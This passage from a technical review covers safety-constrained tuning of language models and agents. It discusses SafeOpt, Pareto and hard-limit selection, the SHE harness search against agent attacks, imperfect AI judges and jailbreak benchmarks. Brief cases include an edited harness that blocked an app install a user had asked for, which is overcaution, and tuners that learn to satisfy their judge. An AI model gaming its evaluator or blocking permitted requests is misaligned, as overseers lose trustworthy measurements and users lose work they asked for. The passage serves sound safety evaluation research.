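Suppose the maximum allowed unsafe rate is 10%, the upper bound on the rate at the current learning rate is 4%, and the unsafe rate can rise by at most 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in learning rate. The developer can then raise the learning rate by half a tenfold step, to about 3.2 times its current value. If the upper bound there is 7%, the next move can be only a quarter of a step. (Sui and colleagues maximize a reward that must stay above a threshold, so their signs are reversed.) The search slows as it nears the boundary, and it cannot cross an unsafe region to reach a safe one beyond it.

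Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every configuration SafeOpt tests is safe and the search finds nearly the best configuration it can safely reach. They also simulated SafeOpt on data from electrical stimulation of rats with spinal cord injuries, where bad settings can cause pain. It explored much of the reachable space with very few unsafe choices, while an ordinary optimizer quickly chose an unsafe setting.

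The proof requires the developer to know an upper bound on the function's *norm*, a number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that nobody can currently derive this bound from realistic prior knowledge. In practice, programmers have replaced the calculated width of the uncertainty range with a fixed value, such as two standard deviations. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function under each of three conditions:

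| How the uncertainty range was set | Runs with an unsafe test |
|---|---|
| Fixed at two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Calculated from a norm that was too low | 1,338 |
| Calculated from the true norm | 0 |

The mathematics worked when its assumptions held, but a user with a real system would not know whether they held. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) both make this criticism. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) addresses it by estimating the norm from data, and gives a safety proof for the resulting algorithm.

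Fiedler and colleagues' alternative drops the norm and relies only on the maximum slope and a maximum measurement error. An engineer may know both for a machine, but the slope is hard to guess for a language model. In the multiplication experiments by Li, Pandey and Chen, when every problem accepted the same wrong answer, cheating under Adam rose by about 15 points per tenfold increase in learning rate between 0.0003 and 0.001, and by about 120 points per tenfold increase between 0.001 and 0.003. A developer who had estimated the maximum slope, *K*, from the first interval would have been too low by a factor of eight, and would have found out only by testing an unsafe configuration.

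Most developers can test language models in isolation, where an unsafe answer reaches nobody. This lets them test unsafe configurations, so they do not need SafeOpt's assumptions.

### Weighted sums, hard limits and Pareto sets

Once a developer measures both performance and safety, the tuner needs a rule for combining them. *SHE* (Safety Harness Evolution; Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses one such rule to improve an AI agent's harness, which it divides into a system prompt, a set of safety rules, a memory of past failures and a policy on tool use. In each of 20 rounds, a language model diagnoses failures and edits the part responsible. SHE keeps the edited harness only if its safety score rises and its utility score does not fall.

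The search used 15 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, each under normal conditions and five kinds of attack. Qu and colleagues then tested the result on 185 reserved tasks. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent throughout and tried three models as the editor. SafeHarness is an earlier, fixed design.

| Harness | Unsafe without an attack | Attacks that succeeded | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
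| No defence | 42.9% | 34.6% | 38.7% |
| SafeHarness | 42.8% | 17.1% | 31.6% |
| SHE, before the search | 25.7% | 8.6% | 33.5% |
| SHE, edited by GPT-5.5 | 19.8% | 5.5% | 47.6% |
| SHE, edited by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.6% | 4.3% | 40.4% |
| SHE, edited by GLM-5.2 | 24.0% | 5.9% | 36.0% |

The starting design cut the rate of successful attacks by 26 points. The search with GPT-5.5 cut it by only 3 more points but raised utility by 14.

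Which of the three edited harnesses comes out best depends on the rule used to compare them. A *weighted sum* subtracts *w* times the attack rate from utility. The GPT-5.5 version scores highest if *w* is below 6, and the DeepSeek version scores highest if *w* is above 6. The developer has to decide how much utility one point of safety is worth, and enough extra utility can make up for any amount of harm.

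Under a *hard limit*, the developer chooses the configuration with the highest utility among those that meet a safety requirement. If at most 5% of attacks may succeed, only the DeepSeek version qualifies. If the limit is 6%, all three qualify and the GPT-5.5 version has the highest utility. This method suits a developer who can say what level of harm is unacceptable. The chosen configuration tends to be close to the limit, where a lucky measurement can hide a violation, so the developer should require a statistical test that the true rate is below the limit, not just a measured rate below it. *MultiRisk* (2025) applies several hard limits at once when filtering a language model's output, and reports that it controlled both harmfulness and uncertainty.

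A configuration belongs to the *Pareto set* if no other configuration beats it on one measure without doing worse on another. The GLM version is excluded because the GPT-5.5 version is better in all three columns. The other two remain, and the developer chooses between them after seeing the trade-off.

A weighted sum can miss members of the Pareto set. If a fourth harness had a 4.9% attack rate and 43% utility, neither of the two remaining versions would beat it on both measures, yet no value of *w* would select it. A hard limit of 5% on the attack rate would select it.

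*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) extends Learn then Test so that developers can combine a Pareto set with hard limits. The method uses one part of the data to find and order the Pareto set, and another part to test its members in sequence. Testing every limit matters. In a network-scheduling example that Farzaneh and Simeone describe, certifying only one of two risks left the other above its limit in 83% or 87% of runs, depending on which risk they certified.

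SHE's acceptance rule resembles a Pareto comparison between the new harness and the current one. It has no fixed limit, so it can show that a harness has improved but not that it is safe enough. Even without any attack, the final GPT-5.5 version was still unsafe on about 37 of the 185 reserved tasks. That result supports claiming a true unsafe rate below about 25%, but not below 10%.

### Does the safety measure become a target?

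One objection to adding safety to the tuning rule is that the tuner will select configurations that do better on the safety test without being safer. This can happen by chance alone. Suppose 20 configurations all have a true unsafe rate of 5%, and the developer tests each on 180 answers. The lowest measured rate will typically be about 2%, even though that configuration is no safer than the others.

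New prompts remove this kind of error, but a developer who changes the configuration after seeing the new results and then tests again on those prompts has started to tune on them too. If the developer plans to test up to ten final candidates on a reserve set, each candidate needs 528 failure-free answers instead of 299, and the candidates must not depend on earlier results from that set. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* states the same condition for its Learn then Test comparison. SHE writes new edits in response to past failures, so a developer would have to certify its final harness on data the search had not used.

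Testing on new prompts does not help show that a configuration is safe if the tuner has learned to satisfy the judge. In SHE's main experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote the edits and judged the results, during the search and on the reserved tasks. One edit stopped the agent from installing apps, after a user had asked it to download the best note-taking app. The judge counted installation as unsafe, but many users would think they had asked for it. The search might have produced a different rule under a different judge.

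Three pieces of evidence suggest that SHE's gains were not just an effect of GPT-5.5's preferences. The version DeepSeek edited had a lower attack rate than the one GPT-5.5 edited, so the judge did not simply favour its own edits. SHE also screens out edits that look like ways to exploit the evaluator. Most importantly, Qu and colleagues tested the evolved harness on AgentHarm, a separate benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge. The harm score fell from 19.8% before the search to 9.8% after it, and refusals of harmful requests rose from 78.4% to 86.4%.

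The objection is therefore a reason to keep a separate final test, not to leave safety out of tuning. The workflow search by Shao and colleagues, described earlier, left safety out and produced an agent that rarely refused harmful coding requests.

### Imperfect judges

A judge's mistakes also change what a passing score means. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for them with a small set of human labels. Let *t* be the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. A true unsafe rate equal to the limit *L* then produces a flagged rate of

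*f* + (*t* − *f*)*L*.

For example, people label 1,025 answers and find 25 unsafe. The judge flags 20 of those 25 and wrongly flags 20 of the 1,000 safe ones, so *t* is 80% and *f* is 2%. If the limit is 5%, the judge would flag 5.9% of answers from a model exactly at the limit. The developer then has the judge score 10,000 further answers. Feng and colleagues' formula allows for uncertainty in *t* and *f* as well as in the new answers, so a model passes only if the judge flags less than about 4.9% of them. To have a better than even chance of passing, a model needs a true unsafe rate below about 3.7%, or about 4.5% if the developer knew *t* and *f* exactly. When the judge is poor, a test that uses only the human labels can have more statistical power.

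Farzaneh and Simeone describe another way to combine true labels with labels from a judge. In a simulation with 20 configurations, their method certified 94% of the reliable ones after 80 true labels, compared with 59% without the judge. They simulated the judge by adding small errors to the true results, so a real judge may help much less.

Tuning can make an earlier check of the judge out of date. If the tuner favours configurations whose harmful answers the judge misses, *t* might fall from 80% to 40%. With the old passing score, a model with a true unsafe rate of about 7.5% would then pass half the time, despite the 5% limit. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a certificate for a judge's error rate on one fixed model and one distribution of prompts. A new configuration can produce different answers, so the developer should recalculate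 *t* and *f* from a human-labelled sample of the final configuration's answers.

### Test prompts that differ from real use

All of these guarantees assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. Suppose a model responds unsafely to half of the requests in one category and to none elsewhere. If that category makes up 2% of the test prompts but 10% of real requests, the measured unsafe rate is 1% while the actual rate is 5%. Farzaneh and Simeone list such shifts as an open problem.

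The difference can be large. With reasoning switched off, the 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model described earlier would easily meet a 5% limit on failures for StrongReject's plainly worded requests, but its failure rate on WildJailbreak's disguised requests was almost 15%.

A developer can set a limit for each category of request and correct for the number of categories, so that a common, harmless category can't mask a dangerous one. After release, the developer can update the estimate using failures that occur in use. Neither step covers an attacker who searches for prompts that work, because those prompts do not come from any distribution the developer could have sampled. For such attackers, the developer can only test against the strongest attacks available and report the result as a rate for those attacks.
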